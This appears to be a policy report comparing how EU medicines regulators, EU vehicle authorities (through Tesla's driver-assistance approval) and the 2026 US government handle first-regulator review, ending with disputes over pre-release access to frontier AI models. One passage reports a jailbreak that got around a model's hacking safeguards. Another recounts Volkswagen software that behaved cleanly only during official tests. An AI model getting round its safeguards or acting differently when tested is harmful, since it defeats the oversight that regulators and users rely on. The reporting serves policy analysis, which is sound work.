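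The company also decides who can object, because only the countries on its list take part. In the three-regulator example, a developer could choose the lenient country as its reference state, list the moderate one and leave out the strict one. The strict regulator could not object, though the developer would give up that country's market for a while. To enter that market later, the developer would need mutual recognition, and an objection at that stage could endanger the licences it already had.

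EU institutions reached a political agreement on new pharmaceutical legislation in 2025. The Commission's original proposal kept both routes and the procedure for settling disputes (EU Monitor, *Artikelen bij COM(2023)192*, 2023).

### When another country objects

A listed country may reject the assessment only if it sees a potential serious risk to public health. That means a significant probability that the medicine, used as the company proposes, will cause a serious hazard. The European Commission's *Guideline on the definition of a potential serious risk to public health* (2006) describes such cases as exceptional.

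A country that merely disagrees with the reference state must accept its decision. Denmark approved a generic antidepressant made by the company Synthon, but Britain refused to recognise the approval because its regulator thought the product was not similar enough to the original. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Britain had no right to reopen that question, and that its breach was serious enough for Synthon to seek damages.

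If a country does see a serious risk, the dispute can go through four stages:

1. The case goes to a coordination group in which every member state has a seat. The group hears the company and has 60 days to reach agreement.
2. If it fails, the reference state refers the case to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The agency's committee on human medicines has 60 days to give an opinion, which it can extend by up to 90 days. It can decide by majority if its members do not all agree.
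3. The company can ask the committee to re-examine an opinion it dislikes, which takes roughly another two to four months.
4. The European Commission turns the opinion into a decision that binds the reference state and every listed country. They have 30 days to grant, change or revoke their licences.

Countries that accepted the assessment may license the medicine while the EMA considers the dispute, but they too must follow the final decision. An objection can therefore lead to a refusal in every country involved, including the reference state, whereas an ordinary refusal by one country does not bind the others.

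The company cannot end a dispute by withdrawing only from the country that objected. The coordination group still considers the objection, since patients in the remaining countries would face the same risk. Withdrawing from every country normally ends the dispute, but the company must then give up any licence it already has. It can apply again later.

Europe tried a weaker system in the 1970s and 1980s. Countries only had to take "due account" of an approval elsewhere, and a joint committee gave non-binding opinions. National regulators objected to almost every application. The present system works better largely because an objecting country has to prove its case and can be overruled.

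### Few formal disputes, many early withdrawals

*An analysis of marketing authorisation applications via the mutual recognition and decentralised procedures* (Ebbers, Langedijk and colleagues, 2015) covers all 10,392 procedures that finished between 2006 and 2013. Only 377 of them, or 3.6 percent, went to the coordination group. The group settled 272 itself, and the other 105 went on to the EMA. Of the 377 medicines, 307 won approval, so formal objections stopped 70, or about 7 in every 1,000 applications.

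Disputes also fell from 14.5 percent of procedures in 2006 to 1.6 percent in 2013. Companies probably learned to prepare better applications, and regulators to resolve disagreements earlier. But Ebbers and colleagues note that companies may also have withdrawn doubtful applications sooner or avoided countries likely to object. Either would reduce disputes without making any medicine safer.

The official records do not include early withdrawals, so the researchers surveyed companies about them. Sixteen of the 58 companies they approached replied, describing 208 procedures. About 11 percent of those had ended in refusal or withdrawal before reaching the coordination group. In another 10 percent, the company had withdrawn from at least one country, and nearly all of those medicines were approved in the other countries. The sample is small and includes few generics makers, whose European association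 declined to take part. Even so, far more applications seem to fail before a formal dispute than during one.

Some of those early failures show the system working. A company may see a draft assessment, realise that its study was poor and give up. Others may be forum shopping, since a company can withdraw and resubmit with different claims or in different countries. The survey did not track where the withdrawn medicines went next, so it cannot show how common each is. A release rule for AI could make this much easier to study by keeping a permanent record of each model's applications, withdrawals and refusals.

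Mutual recognition led to disputes nearly five times as often as the decentralised procedure, in 8.6 percent of cases compared with 1.8 percent. One likely reason is that a country that has already licensed a medicine is reluctant to change the terms. A company can also withdraw more easily when it has no licence to lose. For AI, this is a reason to let other regulators comment on a draft before the first regulator publicly commits itself.

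Countries have also applied the serious-risk test somewhat loosely. Forty of the 377 disputes concerned regulatory or procedural matters, mostly the wording of the product information, and only two of those applications failed. Objections about the design of a clinical study, or about whether a generic worked the same way as the original, succeeded a third of the time. An AI agreement with a vague test for objections would probably attract similar disputes over wording, so it would help to list the dangers that justify an objection, such as assistance with biological weapons.

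### Which countries do companies choose?

The Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, Britain and Sweden were the reference states for 69 percent of the licences in the official index. They also accounted for 78 percent of the disputes, with very different results.

| Reference state | Disputed applications | Ended without approval | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 54 | 29 | 54% |
| Germany | 68 | 9 | 13% |
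| Britain | 51 | 6 | 12% |
| Netherlands | 81 | 4 | 5% |
| Sweden | 37 | 0 | 0% |
| All others | 86 | 22 | 26% |

Denmark stands out in roughly the way one would expect if its regulator was more lenient than the others, with other countries objecting to its assessments and often winning. But there are other explanations. Companies took different kinds of medicine to different countries, and some kinds fail more often. A generics company may also file the same medicine under several names, so one disputed study could account for several of the 29 failures. The researchers did not know how many undisputed applications each country had handled in the period, so they could not calculate how often a country's assessments led to a dispute.

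Companies have many reasons to return to the same few countries. A large agency has specialists in more fields, and one that has assessed a medicine before already knows the evidence. Capacity also limits where companies can apply. Belgium's medicines agency, the FAMHP, offered three slots for new decentralised applications in 2025 and four in 2026, according to its *Strategy paper for Reference Member State request* (2025), and all seven were taken by the time it published the paper. The agency gives priority to active substances it has worked on before. A company that wanted Belgium for its leniency or its strictness might have found no slot available.

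An agency that already turns applicants away should also be less tempted to lower its standards to attract more. This may not protect AI regulators, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. Four slots a year would cover very few of the 1,023 decentralised procedures that the European Commission's *Study on the experience acquired as a result of the procedures* (2020) counted for 2018, but a lenient AI regulator with the same number could review a large share of the world's most capable models.

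Early critics of the system worried mainly about how agencies were funded. In *Regulating Medicines in Europe* (2000), the sociologists John Abraham and Graham Lewis drew on interviews with regulators and company staff in Britain, Germany and Sweden. They argued that national agencies depended on industry fees and competed for applications, chiefly by offering faster reviews. They feared that this speed would harm public health.

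Agencies had a real incentive to compete on speed, but, as with Malta's crypto licences, speed alone does not show that they approved worse medicines. The competition could even have helped patients waiting for a useful drug. To find out whether it did harm, researchers would need to compare the later safety records of similar medicines assessed by different countries. The dispute figures cannot replace that comparison because they cover only cases in which another country noticed a problem and pursued it.

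Companies choose countries to suit their commercial plans. The study that the consultancy EY carried out for the European Commission gives the example of ibuprofen. One country may allow a company to sell it for back pain while another allows it only for migraine, so the company applies where the permitted uses suit it. Regulators tolerate this because the product is well understood and each country's rules apply to its own patients. It would be harder to tolerate with a frontier model that could help someone in any country attack a power grid.

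### Why the newest medicines go through one procedure

Companies cannot choose a reference state for the medicines the EU knows least about. The central procedure is compulsory for gene and cell therapies, biotechnology products, medicines for rare diseases, and new active substances for conditions such as cancer, HIV and diabetes. The regulation's stated reason is that new technologies need a consistently high level of scientific evaluation if patients and doctors are to trust the results.

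A company applies to the EMA, whose committee appoints two of its members to lead the assessment. Every member state has a seat on the committee, and the other members can comment on the leaders' work. *Improving Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Authority*, which compares the EMA with EFSA, points out that national regulators therefore settle their scientific differences before the EMA gives its opinion. The committee has 210 days, not counting the time the company spends answering questions. The Commission, which nearly always follows the opinion, then issues one decision for the whole EU.

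This makes sense for unfamiliar products. A generics maker mainly has to show that its copy behaves like a medicine doctors have used for years, and any competent regulator can check that. Few people in Europe may understand the risks of a new kind of gene therapy, and they probably do not all work for the same national agency. Regulators are also more likely to disagree about such products, just as rating agencies are more likely to disagree about complex securities, so the choice of regulator matters more.

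The central procedure also solves much of the fee problem. The EMA got 91.4 percent of its income in 2025 from evaluating medicines and related work, so it depends heavily on the industry, as the national agencies in Abraham and Lewis's study did. But a company with a new cancer drug can only lobby the EMA or complain about it. It can't threaten to take its fee to another agency, because it has to go through the EMA to sell the drug in the EU.

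The EMA's committee seeks consensus, so its decisions can lean towards the views of its most cautious members. EY found that a generics company using the central procedure would probably have to accept the most conservative country's view, which is one reason such companies prefer the decentralised route. In the three-regulator example, requiring everyone's approval blocked almost a third of safe models. The EMA's committee is unlikely to be that strict, because it can outvote a single objector.

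In 2025 the committee recommended 104 medicines and gave negative opinions on seven, while companies withdrew another 20 applications, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Key figures in 2025*. About four in five succeeded, but this rate is a poor measure of how strict the committee is, because companies get a good idea of their chances beforehand. The agency received 647 requests for scientific advice that year. The European Ombudsman examined this kind of contact and concluded in 2019 that the agency should manage it carefully and be more open about it, since the public might suspect that early advice would influence the final decision.

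The committee reversed one of the seven negative opinions after a re-examination. It had turned down Rezurock, a treatment for transplant patients whose donor cells attack their organs, but recommended it in January 2026. A first-decision rule would need a similar way to correct mistaken refusals.

The EU can also approve an urgently needed medicine on incomplete evidence for a year at a time, on condition that the company keeps studying it. The Commission revoked one such approval, for the liver drug Ocaliva, in 2024. The European Medicines Agency (2026) reports that the company sued and the courts declined to suspend the revocation in the meantime. AI regulators could give similar one-year approvals to models that people use through the developer's servers, but this would achieve little for models whose files anyone can download.

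By the EU's reasoning, frontier models belong in a central procedure because each one is new by definition and the few specialists who can test it for dangerous abilities are spread across several countries. Letting the company choose the first country would suit older or smaller models, or lightly modified versions of one that regulators have already approved. The comparison with medicines has limits. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that medicines-style approval fits frontier AI, partly because drug regulators usually know which side effects to look for.

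One practical obstacle is speed. The central procedure took an average of 421 days in 2025, from the start of the evaluation to the Commission's decision, and even the accelerated version took 209, by which time a frontier model might well be out of date. A model review could be far quicker, because companies used much of that time to answer questions and no AI regulator would need to wait for a clinical trial. The harder obstacle is that the procedure relies on the Commission's power to bind 27 governments. The United States, China and Britain have no common authority like that, and would have to create one or agree to obey a joint committee.

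A smaller group of countries could still copy how the EMA's committee works. For each model, the group could appoint two lead assessors from different countries, without asking the developer, and let the other countries comment before anyone decides. Small countries that could not run a full assessment alone could contribute a few specialists to a joint team, as they already do for medicines.

### Using a foreign assessment without being bound by it

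Regulators can also share work but decide separately. Under Project Orbis, which the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started in 2019, companies submit cancer drugs to several countries at about the same time. The regulators exchange their reviews and discuss difficult points, but each decides under its own law. In the first case, the United States, Australia and Canada approved a drug combination for endometrial cancer on the same day. Britain, Switzerland and others joined the project later.

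Britain goes further with its International Recognition Procedure, which began in January 2024. A company that already has approval from a trusted regulator, such as the FDA, the EMA or Japan's agency, can submit that regulator's assessment to the British regulator, which aims to decide within 60 days in straightforward cases and 110 days in others. The British regulator can still refuse, and does not have to convince a European committee that the medicine poses a serious risk.

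Neither scheme stops a company from going to the friendliest regulator first, but the company gains less by doing so than it would under a binding first-decision rule. Britain chooses which foreign regulators to trust, and approval from one of them gets the company a quicker review in Britain, not automatic entry. If a regulator on the list became careless, Britain could examine its cases more closely or remove it. A country bound by a first-decision rule would have to keep accepting that regulator's approvals until it persuaded the other countries to change the agreement.

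The main risk is that the second review becomes a formality. A regulator that spends 60 days reading another regulator's assessment will probably miss much of what the first regulator missed. A country that used foreign AI assessments in this way could repeat a few of the most important tests itself, which would guard against the worst mistakes and still save most of the work.

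## Tesla's driver-assistance software: an AI system approved first in the Netherlands

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in the EU to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), software that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road. Other EU countries could accept the Dutch approval, much as Britain can rely on a foreign assessment of a medicine, or wait for a joint vote, which may come on 15 December. The software is more like a frontier model than a crypto exchange or a generic drug is, because it learned to drive from data and examiners must infer its behaviour from tests rather than simply read its rules.

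### One approval for every road in the EU

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the EU, a national authority must approve the type. The authority, or a laboratory it has appointed, tests sample vehicles against detailed rules, including those on brakes, lights and emissions. The carmaker then certifies that each car it builds matches the approved type, and every other member state must allow those cars on its roads. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards, as RDW explains.

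A carmaker can apply to any member state's authority, but may file only one application for a given type. For most vehicles and parts, the choice of authority should matter little, because the rules specify what to measure. Two competent authorities that test the same brakes should get nearly the same stopping distance.

The diesel scandal showed how badly this could go wrong. In September 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. About 8.5 million of the cars were in Europe, where the group had obtained approvals in Germany, Britain, Spain and Luxembourg. At the time, only the authority that had approved a car could withdraw the approval. It often had reasons not to, because carmakers paid for the approval work and could take their next model elsewhere, and some were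 among their country's largest employers. In 2016 German officials accused Fiat of using illegal emissions software too. Italy, which had approved the cars, rejected the accusation, and Germany could do little except complain to the European Commission.

Lenient authorities were only part of the problem. Volkswagen's software fooled American authorities for years, so it would probably have fooled a strict authority too.

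Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, still lets carmakers choose which national authority approves their vehicles, but gives other countries and the Commission more power to correct that authority's mistakes. Countries must now test a minimum number of vehicles already on the market, and can restrict dangerous ones on their own territory even if another country approved them. The Commission can run its own tests, order recalls across the EU and fine a carmaker up to €30,000 per vehicle.

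### When the rules do not fit the technology

Some inventions break the rules because nobody had them in mind when writing them. Under Article 39 of the 2018 regulation, a manufacturer can still get such a product approved if it shows that the product is at least as safe and clean as the rules require. Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, describes the procedure, which has up to four steps:

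1. One national authority may grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country.
2. Any other member state may recognise that approval for its own roads, but none has to.
3. The member states vote, in a committee on motor vehicles, on whether the Commission should authorise the approval for the whole EU. A yes needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.
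4. After a yes, the approval holds everywhere. After a no, the national approvals lapse within six months, according to Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*. This includes the one that started the process.

Recognition is therefore automatic only for products that the rules cover. A country with doubts about a new technology outside the rules can keep it out until the vote, whereas a country that objects to a medicine must show a potential serious risk to public health.

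Ford used the Article 39 route before Tesla did, for BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways.

### Eighteen months of testing in the Netherlands

Tesla has its European head office in Amsterdam, and RDW had approved its earlier cars, so the company had ordinary reasons to apply there. RDW examined the system for more than 18 months, so Tesla did not get a quick decision.

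RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including more than 1,000 test runs by RDW. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe by cars with the software. It compared the test cars with recent Teslas that lacked the software, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

Tesla tried to speed up the approval by announcing on X that it expected a decision in February and encouraging owners to contact RDW to thank it and show their enthusiasm. RDW asked them to stop, saying the messages took up staff time and would not affect the schedule. Schröder (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD in Europa* that internal e-mails also show Tesla pressuring the authority during the review. RDW granted the approval on 10 April, about two months after the date Tesla had announced, so the campaign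 does not seem to have sped up the decision much.

Existing rules allowed hands-free systems on motorways, and similar systems elsewhere if drivers kept their hands on the wheel. Tesla's software goes further by letting drivers take their hands off the wheel in towns and on country roads. They remain responsible for the car and must watch the road and be ready to take over at once. Sensors track their eyes and hands. If drivers are inattentive, the car warns them and eventually disables the system for a while.

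### Who followed and who waited

Lithuania was the first country to recognise the Dutch approval, followed by Estonia, according to *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels group that campaigns for road safety. Belgium and Denmark joined them on 10 June, and Slovenia had followed by September. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that these five countries did no testing of their own. Together with the Netherlands, they have about 42 million people, or 9 percent of the EU's population.

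Five more governments had approved the system based on one set of tests. Outside groups sometimes examined it more closely. The Danish motoring association FDM, for example, did its own assessment and said it had found a serious error in how the car behaved.

Finland took longer. In June Traficom said that its overall view was positive, and that the system often made safer decisions than a human driver. But it had several doubts about Finnish conditions:

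- If the car makes a sudden mistake on a slippery road, a driver whose hands are off the wheel must first grab it, possibly while it is turning.
- The software overtakes on two-way roads where bends and hills block the view. Tesla's own manual warns that it does not work at its best on roads with sharp curves.
- Drivers could let the car go up to 50 percent over the speed limit it had detected.

With that margin, a car could drive at 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street. Tesla justified it by saying that the software sometimes misreads the limit, and that a car driving exactly at the limit can disrupt traffic when everyone else is speeding. The first reason is sensible, because a car that mistakes an 80 km/h road for a 60 km/h one needs some way to keep up with traffic. But the setting also let drivers speed deliberately, and Traficom pointed out that speeding is very common in Finland.

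Only about 6,500 cars in Finland could run the software, so the country lost little by waiting. Sweden was also unhappy about the speed margin and indicated it might vote against the system. France's transport minister refused the system in July, according to *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l’UE* (Loupia, 2026).

### What Tesla changed to win votes

Germany had more bargaining power. Its transport minister, Steffen Bilger, met Tesla in September, and they agreed on a margin of 10 percent. Tesla also offered to drop the name Full Self-Driving, which the ministry considered misleading. On 6 October Bilger said that Germany would push for quick approval across the EU (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*), but Germany had still not recognised the Dutch approval.

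On 3 November RDW approved the new limit and other changes Tesla requested, according to Afonso (2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On 16 November it approved further restrictions, including a requirement that drivers hold the wheel at high speed, according to San Vicente (2026, *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*).

| | As approved in April | After the November changes |
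|---|---|---|
| Name | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Tesla Assisted Driving |
| Highest margin over the speed limit | 50% | 10%, returning to zero whenever the car starts |
| Top speed in a 50 km/h street | 75 km/h | 55 km/h |
| Hands above 130 km/h | Could be off the wheel | Must be on the wheel |

Tesla also tightened its monitoring of drivers, so that inattentive ones get a warning sooner.

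The right to withhold recognition therefore changed the product after the first regulator had approved it. RDW had found the system safe enough with the 50 percent margin, and Tesla had spent months defending that margin. Tesla gave up most of the margin when it needed votes from countries that disliked it. Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's population. If both had opposed the system, they would have needed only Sweden and one other country to block it.

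A small country acting alone would have had much less influence. Finland could keep the software out of 6,500 cars, too few to give Tesla much reason to redesign anything. Finland's doubts mattered mainly because it had a vote and larger countries shared some of them.

RDW did not have to amend its approval in November, because it judged that the altered software still met the original conditions. 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that RDW informed the nine other countries that had recognised the approval by then. This arrangement was convenient when the changes made the system more cautious, but it also lets the first authority decide whether a less cautious update needs a new approval. Countries that rely on its decision should therefore care a good deal about how it makes that judgment. AI regulators would face this question constantly, because developers keep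 updating their models.

Finland also recognised the approval on 10 November, a week after the margin fell, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). Italy followed later that month. Its deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, had already declared support for EU-wide approval after talking to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, so ministers were probably considering more than safety tests.

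On 4 December France announced that it would vote yes. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that the French government, which had said in September it would run its own tests, asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely in France and attend quickly to French drivers' feedback.

Twelve countries, including the Netherlands, now allow the system. If all twelve vote for it and Germany and France join them, it will have 14 votes, one short of the 15 required. The supporters must also represent 65 percent of the population, so two large countries matter more to Tesla than several small ones.

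The vote may slip again. The committee had discussed the system at two earlier meetings without voting, and the December meeting moved from the 1st to the 7th and then to the 15th (Faisal, 2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*). Jakobi reported on 2 December that, according to a letter from the Commission, everyone involved thought the system needed further technical changes before EU-wide approval. The Netherlands had submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November. Musk told shareholders on 3 December that he expected approval that month.

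### A safety file the public cannot read

Popa reports that the Dutch assessment has been confidential since Tesla asked for secrecy in 2024. RDW says that manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information, which limits what it can publish. Other authorities could see more than the public did. Traficom, for example, went through documents with both Tesla and RDW. But independent researchers and other road users could not check the evidence.

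Tesla says that collisions are up to seven times less likely per kilometre with the system on than with manual driving alone, according to GB News' *Tesla's self-driving technology approved in Europe for first time*. NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) reports that in June independent researchers called the safety statistics Tesla had given RDW misleading marketing. Such comparisons can easily make a system look safer than it is, for example if drivers switch it on mostly on easy roads.

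RDW replied that Tesla had not supplied misleading data, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). RDW's own comparison sounds fairer, because it used European data to compare cars with the software to similar new Teslas without it. RDW also relied on its own tests. But it has described this work without publishing the results, so outsiders can judge whether the method was sensible but not how comfortably the system passed.

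RDW's experience since April is encouraging but limited. By June nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the software in the Netherlands, without what RDW calls relevant incidents. In late November RDW said that no relevant incident had required it to intervene, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026). The Netherlands has roughly five road deaths per billion kilometres driven, so 24 million kilometres of ordinary driving would result in about 0.1 deaths on average. Even a system twice as dangerous as a human driver would probably have caused no deaths in those first months.

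RDW makes Tesla report monthly instead of yearly for now, which should help it spot less serious problems sooner.

ETSC asked for the evidence in April. Its director, Antonio Avenoso, argued in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) that research had found no convincing evidence that assisted driving makes cars safer than the crash-avoidance equipment the EU already requires. He also cited two American investigations of Tesla's software, one into cars running red lights and the other into failures to warn drivers when camera visibility was poor. In March, American crash investigators had concluded that drivers' overreliance on assistance systems contributed to two fatal crashes.

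RDW says that the European and American versions of the software are not comparable. That is a reasonable answer to the reports of American cars running red lights, although drivers have also filmed the system crossing solid lines in the Netherlands. It is a weaker answer to concerns about overreliance, because drivers in either place can rely too much on the software and may pay less attention as it improves. If the versions are not comparable, Tesla also can't use American crash statistics to show that the European one is safe.

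ETSC also wanted a public discussion before the vote. If the Commission authorises Tesla's system, it must then adapt the general rules to the technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the technology. A committee that meets in private would therefore be deciding whether Europe wants hands-free driving in cities at all, and outside groups would have no formal chance to comment.

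It also asked who would investigate a serious crash. Europe has no equivalent of the American crash investigators, and a country that relied on Dutch testing may not have the staff to examine the software. ETSC (2026) reports that at a meeting on 1 July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would monitor the system for the countries that had recognised its approval. RDW replied that it would contact a country's authorities if something happened there. This leaves much of the monitoring to countries that may never have tested the system.

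Secrecy probably also affected what governments bargained over. Anyone could read about the name and the speed margin in the manual, so ministers could object to them in public and claim credit when Tesla gave in. Without the test results, it is harder to discuss how quickly a driver can regain control on ice. An agreement on AI models could give every participating regulator the full file in confidence and require the one that decides first to publish its main results, leaving out anything that would help someone misuse the model.

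### If the Dutch decision had bound everyone

Under a first-decision rule, RDW's approval on 10 April would have applied in all 27 EU countries at once, and Tesla could have offered the system in all of them that spring under its old name and with the 50 percent margin. Finland would have raised its questions after RDW's decision already bound it, and Germany would have had no vote to trade for a lower limit. RDW could still have tightened the conditions later, and other countries could have restricted the cars if they showed that the cars were dangerous. But Tesla would have had much less reason to agree to changes in the meantime.

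RDW might have acted differently if it had known that it was deciding for everyone. It could have consulted the Finns before approving the system, or set a lower margin itself. It would also have faced more pressure, since Tesla was already asking owners to write to RDW when the decision guaranteed access only to the Dutch market.

The risk of an EU-wide refusal after 18 months of tests would also have given Tesla more reason to look for a lenient authority. Tesla might have stayed in Amsterdam anyway because it knew RDW well, but a newcomer without ties to a regulator would have been freer to look for a more lenient one.

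If RDW is right about the system's safety, waiting also left drivers in Germany and France without something that could have prevented some crashes during those eight months. Article 39 limited the effect of the delay by letting willing countries go ahead without needing everyone to agree first.

It also gave the cautious countries evidence from Dutch roads before they had to decide. This would work less well for frontier AI, partly because the whole process has taken more than two years. Finland could safely let the Dutch go first with Tesla's software because using it on Dutch roads didn't endanger people in Finland. But a dangerous AI model released in the Netherlands could harm people in Finland from the first day, whether or not Finland had recognised the approval.

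## The disputes of 2026 over who reviews American AI models first

The Dutch vehicle authority could approve Tesla's software for roads in the Netherlands but not in Finland. In June 2026, by contrast, the American government cut off access to two AI models for users in every country by sending a letter to a company in San Francisco. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that expressly did not authorise any licensing of AI models.

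### Thirty days' access, on a voluntary basis

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals mostly with cybersecurity, but its third section gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a way to review new models before release.

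The agencies had to develop a classified benchmark that measures a model's hacking and related skills, and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know in advance what result would bring its model under review.

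The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early. The public may have to wait longer than the 30 days, since the partners receive the model first.

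The order adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Agencies therefore cannot use the section as a legal basis for licensing, but another clause leaves their existing powers intact, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the review could miss dangerous models if big developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the time is too short. The criteria do look narrow, since a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would apparently not be covered.

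### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they sent him to the Treasury secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

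At 5:21 the next afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

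David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's account the next day. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks describing the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Tom's Hardware, he also said that the administration had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

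Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular piece of code and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and none had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

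The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government had known about the planned release and had not objected. According to the company's side, officials then called at 1 p.m. on the Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, without giving details of the threat. An official said the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable.

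The public evidence favours Anthropic on how serious the jailbreak was. The company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day.

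But nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from people it showed the report to, and the government may have had classified reasons for its decision. The government was probably worried about more than the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite reports that the NSA had wanted emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to get Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

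Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, which let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models after 18 days. Fable was available worldwide again the next day, but Glasswing's foreign members were still waiting for Mythos.

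By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which inconvenienced users in every country, not only the one whose government had demanded a fix. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power to test them.

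### GPT-5.6 starts with about 20 customers

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Fable was still offline. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. A source said the request was made because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

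OpenAI complied and opened a preview to about 20 organisations on 26 June, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those defending computer systems. OpenAI called the limited preview the strongest path to a wider release within weeks.

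GPT-5.6 had not reached OpenAI's highest category of cyber risk in the company's own tests. The model had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not produced a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for a phased release.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

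By mid-July, Anthropic and OpenAI also needed government approval for their lists of partners with early access to their cybersecurity models, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The White House again called participation voluntary.

### The unpublished August framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the order's early-August deadline, and officials presented it to companies at the White House on 4 August. Those present agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). The framework is unclassified, but the administration decided not to publish it. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", an official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

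Some details leaked, and the June order supplies others.

| Question | What is known |
|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk |
| What counts as state of the art? | No clear definition |
| What hacking ability brings a model under review? | A classified threshold |
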